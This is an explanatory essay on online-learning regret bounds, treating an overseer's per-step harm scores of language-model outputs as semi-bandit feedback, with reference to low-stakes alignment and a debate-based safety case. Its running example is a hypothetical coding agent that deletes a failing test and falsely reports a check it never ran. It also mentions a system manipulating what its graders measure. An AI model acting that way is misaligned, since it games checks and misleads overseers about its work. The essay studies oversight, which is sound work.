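# Per-step judgments of language-model outputs as semi-bandit feedback

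## Cumulative harm, regret and what the overseer sees

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies a learner acting over many rounds. In each round, the learner picks an action, incurs some loss, and then finds out something about what happened. When an action has many parts, as a route has roads, the learner may find out the loss for every part, for only the parts it picked, or only the total loss. The second kind of feedback is called semi-bandit feedback.

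An overseer, who may be a person or another model, reads a language model's response and scores it for harm. The overseer can give one score to the whole response or one to each step. Scoring each step takes more work, so the question is whether the extra scores reduce harm, and by how much. One way to answer this is to use online learning theory to derive an upper bound on how much more harm the system does than a reference system over its whole period of use.

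### The low-stakes setting

In April 2021 Paul Christiano, who had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team, described a restricted version of the problem of making AI systems do what people want. He called it low-stakes alignment. Stakes are low when no small set of the system's decisions matters much, so people need only care about its average behaviour over periods far longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain.

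If each decision has low stakes, retraining can correct most of the system's bad behaviour. In an interview published by Filan (2021), Christiano described finding a reward function that captures what people care about well enough, then continually retraining the system on the decisions it actually faces. The system may behave badly for a while on unfamiliar inputs, but its behaviour improves once those inputs enter the training data, and the damage in the meantime is small because each decision has low stakes. Christiano also likes the low-stakes assumption because it concerns the environment rather than the algorithm. He thinks a researcher who instead assumes that the model will adopt whatever objective its trainers use has probably moved most of the difficulty into that assumption.

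Small harms can add up even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano describes a society with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, but which still goes wrong because people cannot understand the pieces. The quantity to bound is therefore the total harm across all decisions.

Let ρ be the largest difference any one decision can make to the total value, and let τ be the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining takes a decision into account. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), who write k for τ, use Christiano's definition that the stakes are low when ρτ is small compared with everything at stake. They note that with a perfect training objective, the system's total value over T decisions can come within a constant times ρτ√T of what an aligned system would have achieved.

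The losses from individual decisions can be summed, even though each decision changes what later ones can achieve, because Christiano defines the value of a decision as what one expects if the system makes that decision now and behaves in an aligned way ever after. The loss of a decision is the aligned decision's value minus its own. When these losses are added along the sequence, the intermediate terms cancel, because the value left after decision 5 is the value from which decision 6 starts. The total is exactly the difference in value between a history of aligned decisions and the history that happened.

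The √T rate is less well supported. Theorists have proved it for gradient descent when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss is not convex. Christiano argues that something similar should hold, at least relative to the best model that training can find, but he presents this argument as heuristic.

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use the setting for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Their hypothetical system is a research agent inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The operators then reset the datacentre. Training continues throughout, with a debate between models to check every answer and action. They do not think current techniques can support a strong version of the argument, and they doubt that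 the most dangerous superhuman systems will ever operate at low stakes.

The assumption does not cover a single irreversible act. In the interview, Christiano imagined a system that behaves well except that it starts killing people in one decision out of every quadrillion, and no guarantee about averages rules that out. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) points out that a learner can meet the usual standard of online learning while making arbitrarily many and arbitrarily severe mistakes, as long as its average excess loss per round goes to zero.

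### Loss, cumulative harm and regret

Each of the T responses has a loss, a number that measures its harm and is 0 if the response is harmless. Cumulative harm, C, is the sum of the T losses.

Whether a given C is bad depends on what was possible. Theorists therefore fix a comparison class: a set of fixed choices, or of fixed policies (rules that assign an action to each input), any of which the learner could have followed from start to finish. Let C* be the cumulative harm that the best member of the class would have caused over the same T rounds, where "best" is a verdict in hindsight. Regret is the difference:

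R = C − C*, and therefore C/T = C*/T + R/T.

Regret divided by T is the average excess harm per response. If R grows more slowly than T, this average shrinks towards zero, so the learner's average harm approaches that of the best member of the class.

The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) has a small example that shows why harm is measured against a reference. In each round somebody must pick A or B, and one of the two is right. Flipping a coin gives T/2 mistakes on average over T rounds. If the right answer is random, no method can do better on average, so no worst-case guarantee on the total number of mistakes can be stronger than what a coin flip gives. A guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best of several advisers is still informative.

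A learner who never randomises cannot achieve even that guarantee. Suppose one adviser always recommends A, another always recommends B, and an adversary always makes the option the learner didn't pick the right answer. After T rounds the learner has made T mistakes, while the better adviser has made at most T/2. The learner can do better by following advisers at random and lowering an adviser's probability after each of its mistakes. With N advisers, the best of whom makes L mistakes, the learner's expected number of mistakes is then at most (1+ε)L + (ln N)/ε, where ε, between 0 and 1/2, controls how much each mistake lowers an adviser's probability.

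Suppose there are 100 advisers and 500,000 rounds, and the best adviser errs in 2% of rounds, making 10,000 mistakes. With the best ε, about 0.02, the bound is roughly 10,429 mistakes, so regret is at most about 429, or 0.0009 extra mistakes per round. The best ε depends on L, which nobody knows in advance, but other methods get a bound of the same order without knowing L. With four times as many rounds and the same 2% error rate for the best adviser, the bound on regret doubles and the bound on extra mistakes per round halves.

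The best adviser accounts for 10,000 of the 10,429 mistakes, and a better regret bound would not reduce that 2%. A regret bound limits how much more harm the learner does than the best policy in the comparison class, but it doesn't limit the total harm. If every policy in the class gives bad medical advice, a learner with zero regret does too.

So the safety claim depends heavily on the choice of class. A larger class lowers C* but makes small regret harder to achieve. For a spam filter, the class might be all linear rules of a certain size. Plaut and colleagues compare their learner with a single policy, that of a mentor it can ask for help, and recommend a mentor who is almost always safe for high-stakes applications. Christiano compares the deployed model with an aligned model of similar ability. This is the comparison we want, but it assumes that training can find such a model about as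 easily as an unaligned one.

The definition also requires losses to lie within fixed limits, usually 0 and 1. Otherwise, according to the textbook, an adversary could shrink the scale of the losses round after round, so that the learner never made up for its first mistake. This requirement is another form of the low-stakes assumption, since ρ limits the harm one decision can do and regret theory needs some such limit.

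### Actions made of parts

A driver takes a network of roads to work every morning. Each route is a composite action, an action made of several parts chosen together, which here are roads. The delay on each road changes from day to day with the traffic, and the delay of a route is the sum of the delays on its roads. The driver wants to keep the total delay over the year small.

Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi (2013), in *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization*, give the general form. Each action uses exactly k of d parts and is written as a list of d zeros and ones, with ones marking the parts it uses. In each round the learner draws an action at random from a distribution it chooses, while an adversary assigns every part a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's loss is the sum of the losses on its k parts. The network in their example carries data packets instead of commuters, and the same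 form covers a website that picks a ranked list of adverts. The comparison class is the set of all permitted actions, so the driver's regret is the year's total delay minus the total delay from driving the best single route every day.

Suppose today's route had three roads, with delays of 4, 11 and 2 minutes. The feedback determines what the driver knows by evening.

- Under full-information feedback the driver learns the delay on every road in the network, driven or not, perhaps because a traffic service publishes them all.
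- Under semi-bandit feedback the driver learns the delay on each road driven (4, 11 and 2) and nothing about the other roads.
- Under bandit feedback the driver learns only how long the journey took, and so knows that the route lost 17 minutes.

The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine, where a gambler sees only the payout of the lever they pull. If an action has only one part, semi-bandit and bandit feedback are the same, and the problem is the ordinary multi-armed bandit.

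A driver who knows that one road took 11 minutes can avoid it tomorrow and keep the other two. With only the 17-minute total, the driver has to infer which road was bad from the totals of overlapping routes on different days, while traffic keeps changing. The smallest regret a learner can guarantee grows as the feedback gets less detailed, by factors worked out in the next two sections.

### A response of ten steps

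Suppose a language model gives responses of k = 10 steps and has n = 8 ways of taking each step. A part is one way of taking one step, so there are d = 80 parts, and each response uses ten of them. This is like a road network with eleven junctions in a row and eight parallel roads from each junction to the next. There are 8^10 possible responses, a little over a billion. A learner that treated each response as a separate option could not realistically try them all, but 80 parts are manageable.

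Theorists call this arrangement a multitask bandit, in which a learner faces k separate problems with n options each and makes one choice in each problem every round. It is the simplest model of a response in steps, but a crude one. A real language model writes text token by token instead of choosing from eight options. The multitask bandit also ignores that what a language model can sensibly do at step 7 depends on what it did at step 6.

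Suppose the model is a coding agent that handles bug reports. At step 6 it deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault, which causes harm of 0.7. At step 9 its summary claims a check that it never ran, which adds 0.2. The other eight steps are harmless. An overseer who scores the whole response reports 0.9, and the harmful steps can't be identified from that total. An overseer who scores each step reports ten numbers, eight of them zero, so the training procedure can discourage the deletion at step 6 without affecting the steps that went well. Full-information feedback would require 80 numbers, 70 of them for actions the agent did not take. To supply those 70, an overseer would have to work out what each untried action would have led to.

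The plan of Buhl and colleagues includes judgments of both single actions and finished papers. While the agent works, models debate questions such as whether a given action is the right next one. When the agent finishes a paper, a separately trained checker debates the whole paper several times, and the company uses it only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues list as an open problem what should count as one action for online training.

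### When step judgments are semi-bandit feedback

Ten scores from an overseer are not necessarily semi-bandit feedback. The theory of Audibert and colleagues carries over to language models only if four conditions hold. None of them can be taken for granted, and later sections test each one.

1. Losses add up. The harm of a response must equal the sum of the harms of its steps. For roads this is trivially true of minutes. For text it can fail in either direction, since a later step may undo an earlier mistake, or steps that look fine singly may do damage together. Buhl and colleagues worry about the second case, errors that are "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful", and expect that catching them may take methods other than debate over single actions.

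2. The overseer judges every step the model took. At 100,000 responses that means a million judgments where whole-response scoring needs 100,000. An overseer who samples steps, or who stops reading at the first error, gives the learner less than semi-bandit feedback.

3. Judgments are right on average. A single score may be off, provided that the errors on each part cancel over many responses. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by judges to wash out in training and worry only about systematic ones. In the version of their bound that allows for error, a second term appears beside ρτ√T, namely ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of cases in which the system still errs after training has done all it can. That term grows in proportion to T, so the average excess no longer shrinks to zero. Step scores and whole-response scores may also go wrong in different ways. In the interview with Filan, Christiano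 took the case of an AI that writes emails for him. He could grade an email as it goes out, or the thread after his friend has replied, or, three years on, what all the emails did for the friendship. Waiting makes the grading easier for a human, and it also leaves more room for the system to manipulate what the human measures. Scoring a step before its consequences are in is grading by foresight.

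4. The same parts recur from response to response. The third way of taking step 4 has to be the same option tomorrow as today, or today's score for it teaches nothing. The driver's roads stay where they are. A model that answers a tax question on Monday and debugs a program on Tuesday may take ten steps both times, but it hardly chooses among the same 80 parts. Even the definition of regret leans on recurrence, because "the best fixed choice" means little when the choices keep changing. What could stand in for exact recurrence is some assumption about similarity. Plaut and colleagues make one for whole actions: if ignoring a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe, then ignoring a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place probably is too. Whether a score for one step of a response carries over to similar steps elsewhere in that way is an empirical matter. If it does not, every response brings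 new parts, d grows along with T, and the learner is always starting again.

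## How a learner uses a score for every chosen part

Suppose for now that the four conditions hold, so that ten scores for a ten-step response are semi-bandit feedback. The learner has then observed the losses of ten of the 80 parts and must decide which parts to choose next time.

The standard algorithm for this, online stochastic mirror descent, needs no assumption about where the losses come from, as long as they lie between 0 and 1. Audibert and colleagues prove their guarantee even against an adversary who knows all the learner's past choices and picks each round's losses accordingly. However, regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the best fixed action only on the losses the adversary actually picked. It doesn't account for how the adversary would have responded if the learner had played that action throughout.

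### One round, worked by hand

For each part, the learner keeps the probability that the next response will use it. The ten-step example has 80 of these probabilities, eight for each step. Each set of eight adds up to 1, and each probability starts at 1/8.

1. The learner draws a response at random, so that each part comes up with its current probability. In the multitask bandit it can draw each step separately.
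2. The overseer scores the ten parts in that response.
3. The learner estimates the loss of all 80 parts. For a part in the response, the estimate is the observed loss divided by the part's probability. For every other part the estimate is zero.
4. The learner multiplies each probability by e^(−η × estimate), then rescales the eight probabilities for each step so that they add up to 1 again. The learning rate η sets how strongly the learner reacts to one score.

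Suppose the coding agent deletes a failing test at step 6, which it had a 0.2 probability of doing, and the overseer gives the deletion a loss of 1. The learner estimates the loss as 1/0.2 = 5, five times the largest loss a part can have. In the other 80% of rounds, the agent does something else at step 6 and the estimate for deletion is 0. The average estimate is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1, which is the true loss.

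With η = 0.1, the deletion's weight falls from 0.2 to 0.2 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.121. The eight weights for step 6 then add up to 0.921, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives deletion a probability of about 0.132. An option whose probability was 0.3 rises to about 0.326, although nobody scored it in this round.

Dividing each observed loss by the probability of choosing that option, which statisticians call importance weighting, corrects for how often the learner chooses it. Suppose option A always has loss 1 and the learner chooses it 20% of the time, while option B always has loss 0.5 and the learner chooses it 50% of the time. Over 100 rounds, the observed losses add up to about 20 for A and 25 for B, so A looks better. After the division, the totals are about 100 for A and 50 for B.

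The name "mirror descent" refers to step 4. Ordinary gradient descent would subtract η times the estimated loss from each probability, which could make some of them negative. Mirror descent subtracts it from a transformed version of each probability, here its logarithm, and then transforms back. When parts constrain one another, as roads in a network do, rescaling isn't enough, and the learner has to find the closest set of probabilities that some mixture of permitted actions can produce.

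### Where √(kdT) comes from

The learner loses something because it starts out ignorant, and something more because its estimates are noisy. The bound of Audibert and colleagues has a term for each:

R ≤ (k ln n)/η + (η/2) × V.

k ln n measures the distance from the uniform starting probabilities to the best fixed action, and each step with eight options adds about 2.1 to it. V is the sum, over all T rounds and all d parts, of each part's probability times the average square of its estimate.

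V stays small because the learner rarely takes the options with very noisy estimates. In the example, the estimate for deletion is 5 with probability 0.2, so its average square is 0.2 × 25 = 5, and multiplying by the probability 0.2 gives 1. For an option with probability 0.01 and loss 1, the estimate is 100 in one round out of a hundred, so its average square is 100 and the product is again 1. No part adds more than 1 per round, so V is at most dT.

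That leaves R ≤ (k ln n)/η + ηdT/2. A small η makes the learner slow to leave its starting point, and a large η makes it overreact to noise. The best compromise gives

R ≤ √(2kdT ln n).

For 100,000 responses of ten steps with eight options each, the best η is about 0.0023 and the bound is about 18,240. With this η, the bad score at step 6 would have lowered the deletion's probability only from 0.2 to about 0.198, so the learner improves through many small updates.

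A regret of 18,240 is about 0.18 per response. Since each step can lose up to 1, that is equivalent to one extra step of maximal harm in every five or six responses, which is a weak safety guarantee. At 10 million responses, the regret falls to 0.018 per response.

Audibert and colleagues also remove the logarithm from the bound by replacing the logarithms in step 4 with a transformation based on square roots. The bound becomes 2√(2kdT), which has the best possible order but a larger constant. In the example it is about 25,300, worse than the bound with the logarithm. It is smaller only when ln n exceeds 4, which requires 55 or more options per step.

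No algorithm can guarantee regret of a smaller order than √(kdT) on every problem of this kind. The multitask bandit shows why, if we ignore constants. Suppose each response has ten steps with eight options each, and at every step seven options cause harm half the time and the eighth slightly less often. Over 100,000 responses, the learner can try each option about 12,500 times, which is enough to detect a difference of roughly 1/√12,500, or 0.0089. If the eighth option is better by only that much, the learner may miss it for most of the period and incur regret of about 0.0089 × 100,000, or 890, at that step. Over ten steps the regret is about 8,900, which is close to √(kdT) = √(10 × 80 × 100,000), or 8,944.

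A learner can instead keep a weight for every composite action and shrink it according to the action's total loss. In the multitask bandit this is equivalent to keeping a weight for each step, because a response's weight is the product of its steps' weights. For other sets of actions it can be much worse. Audibert and colleagues construct a set in which each action uses half of the parts. On this set the method has regret of at least 0.01 × d^(3/2) × √T for any learning rate, even when the learner sees every loss, while mirror descent has regret of order d√T.

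### Losses from a fixed distribution

Assuming that an adversary picks every loss is pessimistic. If each part's loss instead comes from a fixed distribution, the learner can eventually be sure which options are bad, and regret grows far more slowly.

Kveton, Wen and colleagues (2014) analyse a simple method for this case in *Tight Regret Bounds for Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*. For each part, the learner averages the losses it has seen and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, √(1.5 ln t / s), where t is the round and s is the number of times it has seen that part. This gives an optimistic estimate of the part's true loss. The learner then takes the composite action whose parts have the lowest total estimate.

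Suppose that by round 10,000 the learner has tried one option for step 6 a thousand times, with an average loss of 0.10, and another a hundred times, with an average loss of 0.30. Subtracting the allowances of 0.118 and 0.372 gives optimistic guesses of −0.018 and −0.072. The learner takes the second option because it has tried that option too few times to rule it out. If the second option's average loss stays at 0.30, the learner goes back to the first after about forty more tries.

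The regret now depends on the gap Δ, the difference in expected loss between the best composite action and the second best. Showing that an option is worse by Δ takes about (log T)/Δ² tries, and each try adds Δ to the regret, so ruling out the option adds about (log T)/Δ. Kveton and colleagues prove an upper bound of order (kd/Δ) log T for any set of composite actions, and a lower bound that matches it up to a constant. They also prove a bound of order √(kdT log T) that doesn't depend on the gap, which is useful when Δ is tiny.

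The best earlier bound for this method had a factor of k² instead of k. The improvement comes from counting mistakes more carefully. The learner mistakes a bad action for the best one only while the allowances of that action's parts add up to at least half the gap, which usually means that many of the parts have few observations. Taking the action gives all of those parts another observation at once, so the analysis can divide the loss from the mistake among them instead of counting it in full for each.

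These bounds are better at describing how regret grows than at predicting its size. In the ten-step example, suppose each of the 70 inferior options is 0.1 worse than the best option at its step. After 100,000 responses, the version of the bound with the smallest constants for ten steps is about 17 million, although the total loss cannot exceed one million.

### What correlation changes

The factor k in (kd/Δ) log T comes from cases where the losses of the parts move together. Suppose 80 roads form eight separate routes of ten roads each. If every jam hits a whole route at once, the ten delays a driver observes are one observation repeated ten times, and the total delay varies ten times as much as the delay on one road. If the delays are independent, their variations partly cancel, and the total varies only about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as much. The number of trips needed to learn the best route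 is proportional to the square of this variation, so learning takes about ten times as many trips when jams hit whole routes.

Kveton and colleagues allow any correlation between the parts, so they add up the ten allowances. *Combinatorial Bandits Revisited* (Combes, Talebi and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the parts are independent and takes the square root of the sum of the squared allowances, which is smaller. Its bound is of order (√k × d/Δ) log T. The paper shows that in most problems of this kind no reliable algorithm can do better than order ((d − k)/Δ) log T, because a learner who always plays the best action never sees the other d − k parts.

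The assumption of independence is doubtful for the steps of a response, because a request on a subject the model knows poorly is likely to raise the harm of several steps at once.

In the multitask bandit, though, correlation between steps does little harm. The learner can change its choice at step 6 without changing the other nine, so it only needs to compare options within a step. Wang and Chen (2018) prove this in *Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* for a wider family of problems called matroids, in which a learner can improve an action by swapping one part at a time. Their bound doesn't require independence. It sums (log T)/Δᵢ over the inferior options, where Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the option it would replace. With 70 options each worse by 0.1, the sum is 700 ln T, ignoring constants. That is about 8,100 at 100,000 responses and 11,300 at 10 million, while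 √(kdT) grows from about 8,900 to 89,400.

Wang and Chen study Thompson sampling, which replaces the optimistic guess with a random one. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each part's average loss. Each round, it draws one value from each distribution and takes the composite action that would be best if those values were true. It then updates the distributions of the parts it used. In Wang and Chen's simulations, this did much better than methods based on optimistic guesses.

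Outside matroids, the guarantee is weaker. Wang and Chen assume that the parts are independent, and their bound contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of parts in the best action. For ten parts and a gap of 0.1, the constant exceeds 10^72. They give an example showing that some exponential constant is unavoidable, because the learner can't recognise the best action until the draws for all its parts are close to their true values in the same round.

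### Finding the action to take

Each of these methods has to pick one action from a huge set every round. This is easy in the multitask bandit, where the learner can treat each step separately. In real responses, the choice at one step may limit the choices at another. For example, skipping the backup at step 2 might rule out a certain kind of change at step 7. The learner must then search among the permitted combinations.

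Mirror descent is practical when a reasonably short list of linear constraints describes the permitted mixtures of actions. This holds for rankings and for routes through a network without loops, but not for routes through general networks. Even where it holds, one implementation takes time of order d⁶, and d⁶ is about 260 billion in the ten-step example, where d = 80. The method of Combes and colleagues computes a separate index for every composite action, or a billion per response in the same example, although they also describe a much faster variant with almost the same regret.

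The algorithm in Neu and Bartók's *An Efficient Algorithm for Learning with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2013) needs only an optimiser, a program that takes a loss for each part and finds the composite action with the lowest total. For a road network, this is an ordinary route planner. The learner keeps a running total of estimated losses for each part. To explore, it subtracts a random amount from each total before giving the totals to the optimiser, then takes the action the optimiser returns.

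Importance weighting divides by the probability that this procedure picks a given part, but nobody has a formula for that probability. Neu and Bartók estimate its inverse by repeating the draw. After the real action, the learner reruns the random procedure without acting on the results, using new random amounts each time, until the same part comes up again. It then multiplies the observed loss by the number of reruns. If the part has probability 0.2, this takes five reruns on average, so a loss of 1 gives an average estimate of 5, just as before.

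On average, the reruns take at most d calls to the optimiser per round, which is 80 per response in the example. A part with probability q needs 1/q reruns on average, but the learner only does them in the fraction q of rounds that use the part, so each part averages one rerun per round. The learner stops after a fixed number of reruns if the part hasn't come up, which makes the estimates slightly too low. With a limit of √(dT), about 2,800 reruns here, this adds at most about 1,040 to the regret.

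This generality comes with a weaker bound, 3k√(dT(ln d + 1)). In the example it is about 197,000, roughly eleven times the bound for mirror descent. Neu and Bartók left open whether a better choice of random amounts could eliminate the difference.

### When nobody knows what kind of losses to expect

A learner built for fixed loss distributions can fail badly when losses shift, and one built for adversaries doesn't benefit when losses are stable. An AI company can't easily tell which case it is in, because ordinary users may make similar requests every month until a group of attackers finds a new trick.

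*Beating Stochastic and Adversarial Semi-bandits Optimally and Simultaneously* (Zimmert, Luo and Wei, 2019) gives one algorithm for both adversarial and stable losses. Its regret is of order √(kdT) against an adversary and at most of order (kd/Δ) log T when losses are stable. The algorithm can be run without knowing which case applies or how many rounds there will be. Losses count as stable if one composite action is better on average than every other by at least Δ in every round, even if the losses drift or depend on one another.

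The algorithm is related to mirror descent and uses a transformation that treats common and rare parts differently. When a part's probability of being chosen is near 0, the learner rarely sees its loss, as in an ordinary bandit problem, and the square-root transformation dominates. A logarithmic transformation dominates when the probability is near 1, because the learner then sees the loss almost every round, as it would under full information.

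A method designed for √T regret can also achieve log T regret when losses are stable, without having to detect that they are. Consider a single inferior part that the learner uses with probability x in round t. The usual analysis shows that this part adds at most c√(x/t) to the regret in that round, for some constant c. If losses are stable, it also adds at least Δx, where Δ is the extra loss from using the part. Total regret R equals 2R − R, so we can apply the upper bound to 2R and the lower bound to the R that is subtracted. Each round then contributes at most 2c√(x/t) − Δx, which is at most c²/(Δt) for any x. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about ln T, so regret grows at most like log T.

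Zimmert and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated problems in which the learner picks five parts out of ten, over 10 million rounds. With stable losses, it was competitive with the optimistic method of Kveton and colleagues, and Thompson sampling did best. In a second simulation, all ten losses rose and fell together in longer and longer phases, but the gap between good and bad parts stayed the same. They compare this to an attacker who periodically slows down a whole network. Regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds for the optimistic method and Thompson sampling, but not for the new algorithm.

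### Scores that also cover options not taken

A learner can sometimes use the score for one option to judge another. If an overseer judges that deleting a failing test is harmful, the learner may be able to conclude that commenting it out would have been just as harmful. The learner then has more than semi-bandit feedback but less than full information.

*Adversarial Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Graph Feedback* (Wen, 2025) describes such cases with a graph. Each part is a point, and an arrow from part a to part b means that choosing a also reveals the loss of b. One of the paper's examples is online advertising, where many exchanges announce the winning bid, so a bidder can work out what any higher bid would have earned.

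How much the arrows help depends on the independence number α, the size of the largest set of parts in which no part reveals another. Under semi-bandit feedback each part reveals only itself, so α = d. Under full information every part reveals every other, so α = 1. When the learner may choose any k parts, Wen proves that the smallest possible regret, up to logarithmic factors, is of order

k√T + √(αkT).

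The upper bound also covers the multitask bandit, which Wen describes as running several systems in parallel. Suppose the eight options at each step fall into two families of four, and scoring one option also reveals the losses of the other three in its family. Then α is 20 instead of 80, and at 100,000 responses the second term falls from about 8,900 to 4,500. The first term, k√T, is about 3,200 and remains even under full information. Scoring all 80 parts instead of the ten in the response would therefore reduce the order of regret only by a factor of about √n, here 2.8.

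The extra information makes the estimates less noisy. If deletion has probability 0.2 and its family has a total probability of 0.5, the learner observes deletion's loss in half of all rounds. It divides that loss by 0.5 instead of 0.2, so a loss of 1 gives an estimate of 2 instead of 5.

Wen's algorithm also depends on which parts are drawn together. Under semi-bandit feedback, it's enough to draw each part with the right probability. With a graph, the learner may draw groups of parts that all reveal the same losses, and so learn much less than it could. Wen shows that this can raise the regret to order k√(αT). To prevent this, choosing one part must never make another part more likely. Separate draws for each step of a multitask bandit satisfy this condition. When the permitted actions force parts to appear together, no way of drawing them satisfies it, and Wen gives an example in which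 the higher regret is unavoidable.

This assumes that the learner sees the true loss of each part the graph connects to its choice. The bidder can calculate what a higher bid would have earned, but the overseer of a coding agent is usually guessing that two actions are alike. If the overseer treats commenting out a test as equivalent to deleting it, and commenting it out is less harmful, the learner will have the wrong loss for whichever action it didn't try.

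## What a single score for the whole response costs

An overseer who reports only the total harm of each response gives the learner bandit feedback. When the coding agent deletes a test (harm 0.7) and makes a false claim (0.2), the learner sees only the total of 0.9. It can still work out which options are harmful, because it uses the same option in many responses with different choices at the other steps. This takes more responses than learning from step scores, and how many more depends largely on whether the losses of the ten steps rise and fall together.

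### Estimating the parts from totals

In the multitask bandit, the learner can use importance weighting as it does with step scores, but it has to use the total for each of the ten options. If deletion had a probability of 0.2, its estimate is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. An option at step 3 with a probability of 0.5 gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, even though it was harmless.

Over many responses the misplaced blame cancels out. Suppose the other nine steps together cause harm of 0.3 on average. The estimate for deletion averages 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, and the estimate for a harmless alternative at step 6 averages 0.3. Both are too high by 0.3, so the difference of 0.7 is correct. The learner needs only the difference, since it must take one of the eight options at step 6.

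The learner can't find out from total scores alone how harmful a step is in absolute terms. If every option at step 1 became worse by 0.1 and every option at step 2 became better by 0.1, no total would change. So if all eight options at step 6 are harmful, the learner can't trace the harm to step 6, however many totals it sees. This doesn't add to regret, because the best fixed response also has to use one of those eight options. But an engineer who wants to add a ninth, safer option needs to know which step to fix.

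When the learner is free to combine parts as it likes, it can plan its actions so that the arithmetic works out neatly. Rejwan and Mansour (2019), in *Top-k Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback*, consider a learner who may choose any k of the d parts. Take four parts with average losses of 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4, and suppose the learner uses two at a time. There are three ways to split four parts into two pairs. For each split, the learner subtracts the average total of the pair without part 2 from that of the pair with it:

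- parts 1 and 2 against 3 and 4: 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2
- parts 2 and 4 against 1 and 3: 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8
- parts 2 and 3 against 1 and 4: 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

It adds these differences to the total for all four parts, 1.4, and gets 2.8. That sum counts part 2 four times and the other parts cancel, so dividing by four gives 0.7, the loss of part 2. The same totals give the other three losses.

If the parts vary independently, these estimates are as accurate as direct observations. But the scheme needs 2dm rounds to match m direct observations of each part, while a learner with semi-bandit feedback needs dm/k rounds, a twentieth as many when k = 10.

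### An upper bound of order k^(3/2)·√(dT)

We can derive an upper bound for the multitask bandit from the results for ordinary bandits. The derivation is our own, but each part of it is standard. We give each step its own bandit learner, and every learner receives the total as its loss.

1. A learner with n options and losses between 0 and 1 has regret of at most √(2nT ln n). This is the bound for step scores with k = 1.
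2. The total lies between 0 and k, so the regret of each learner is at most k times as large, or k√(2nT ln n).
3. There are k such learners, so the regret of the whole response is at most k²√(2nT ln n). Since n = d/k, this equals k^(3/2)·√(2dT ln n).

In the ten-step example with T = 1,000,000, the bound is about 577,000. With step scores, the same method has a bound of about 57,700. It is ten times smaller only because each learner then gets a loss between 0 and 1, instead of a number with a larger range.

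Actions whose parts constrain one another need a more general method. In *Towards Minimax Policies for Online Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Kakade (2012) keep a weight for each of the N composite actions and estimate the losses of the parts from the totals. If no total exceeds 1, regret is at most 2√(3dT ln N). For responses whose total can reach k, we multiply this bound by k. The multitask bandit has N = n^k, so ln N = k ln n and the bound becomes 2k^(3/2)·√(3dT ln n), which is the same order as before with a larger constant.

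In the general case, the estimates become extremely noisy if the learner stops trying some combinations of parts. Bubeck and colleagues therefore reserve a share of the rounds for exploration. They represent each action as a point in d-dimensional space and find the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the points. In the exploration rounds, the learner tries only actions whose points touch the ellipsoid, because these actions cover enough different directions to measure every combination that matters. With d = 80, exploration needs at most 3,241 of the billion possible responses.

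In the example, the method explores in about 2.4% of rounds, or some 23,500 out of a million. It draws these exploratory responses from the same distribution throughout, so an AI company using it would give some users responses that it already had good reason to think harmful.

### Why the bound can't be improved

In 2013 nobody knew whether the factor k^(3/2) was necessary. Audibert and colleagues had proved that on some problems every learner who sees only totals has a regret of at least 0.02 × k√(dT). They conjectured that a better algorithm would achieve a regret of order k√(dT). Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi had made the same conjecture in 2012 for a driver who learns only the journey time.

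*Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2017) refuted both conjectures with a multitask bandit on which every learner has regret of order at least k^(3/2)·√(dT), up to a logarithmic factor.

Before the first round, the adversary secretly picks one option at random at each step to be the good one. In each round, it draws a single random number Z with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Good options have a loss of 1/2 + Z − ε that round, and all others have a loss of 1/2 + Z. Because Z adds the same amount to every possible response, it never affects which response is best.

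The learner receives a total of k/2 + kZ, minus ε for each good option it used. Every part has the same noise Z, so the total has standard deviation kσ and variance k²σ². If the noise were independent across parts, as in the construction of Audibert and colleagues, the variance would be only kσ².

The adversary sets ε = σ√(kd/(4T)), which is small enough that the noise hides it. With σ = 0.1 and a million responses, ε is about 0.0014, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 1. The rest of the proof shows that a million totals are too few to find the good options.

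1. Take step 6, and compare the real problem with an altered one in which the good option at step 6 has lost its advantage. In the altered problem, the scores contain no information about which option was good. Averaged over the eight places it could be, the learner uses that option in T/n rounds, or 125,000.
2. The totals in the two problems differ only in rounds when the learner uses that option, and then only by 0.0014 on average. A standard measure of how well data distinguish two hypotheses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two normal distributions with the same variance, it is the squared difference in means divided by twice the variance. Here that is ε²/(2k²σ²), or one millionth per round. Over 125,000 rounds it adds up to 0.125.
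3. Pinsker's inequality limits how differently the learner can behave in the two problems. With a divergence of 0.125, the probability of any event differs by at most √(0.125/2) = 0.25. So in the real problem, the learner uses the good option in at most a quarter of a million rounds more than in the altered one.
4. To cover every n from 2 upwards, the proof replaces T/n with T/2. The learner then uses the good option in at most three quarters of the rounds and misses it in at least T/4.
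5. Each miss costs ε, and there are k steps. Regret is therefore at least k × (T/4) × ε = σk^(3/2)·√(dT)/8.

With σ = 0.1, that comes to about 3,500. If the noise were independent, the largest advantage the adversary could hide would be √k times smaller, so the same argument would give k√(dT). This is why the older lower bound was too low by a factor of √k.

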